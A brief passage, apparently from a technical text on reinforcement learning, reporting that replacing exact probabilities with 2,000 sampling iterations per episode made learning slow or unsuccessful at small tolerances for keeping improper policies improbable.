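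These results use exact probabilities, which are feasible to compute only for small problems. When Ho and colleagues approximated them with 2,000 iterations of a standard sampling method per episode, the agent struggled to find the best policy at a tolerance of 0.01 and learned slowly at 0.1. Sampling is therefore hardest at the small tolerances that keep improper policies improbable.
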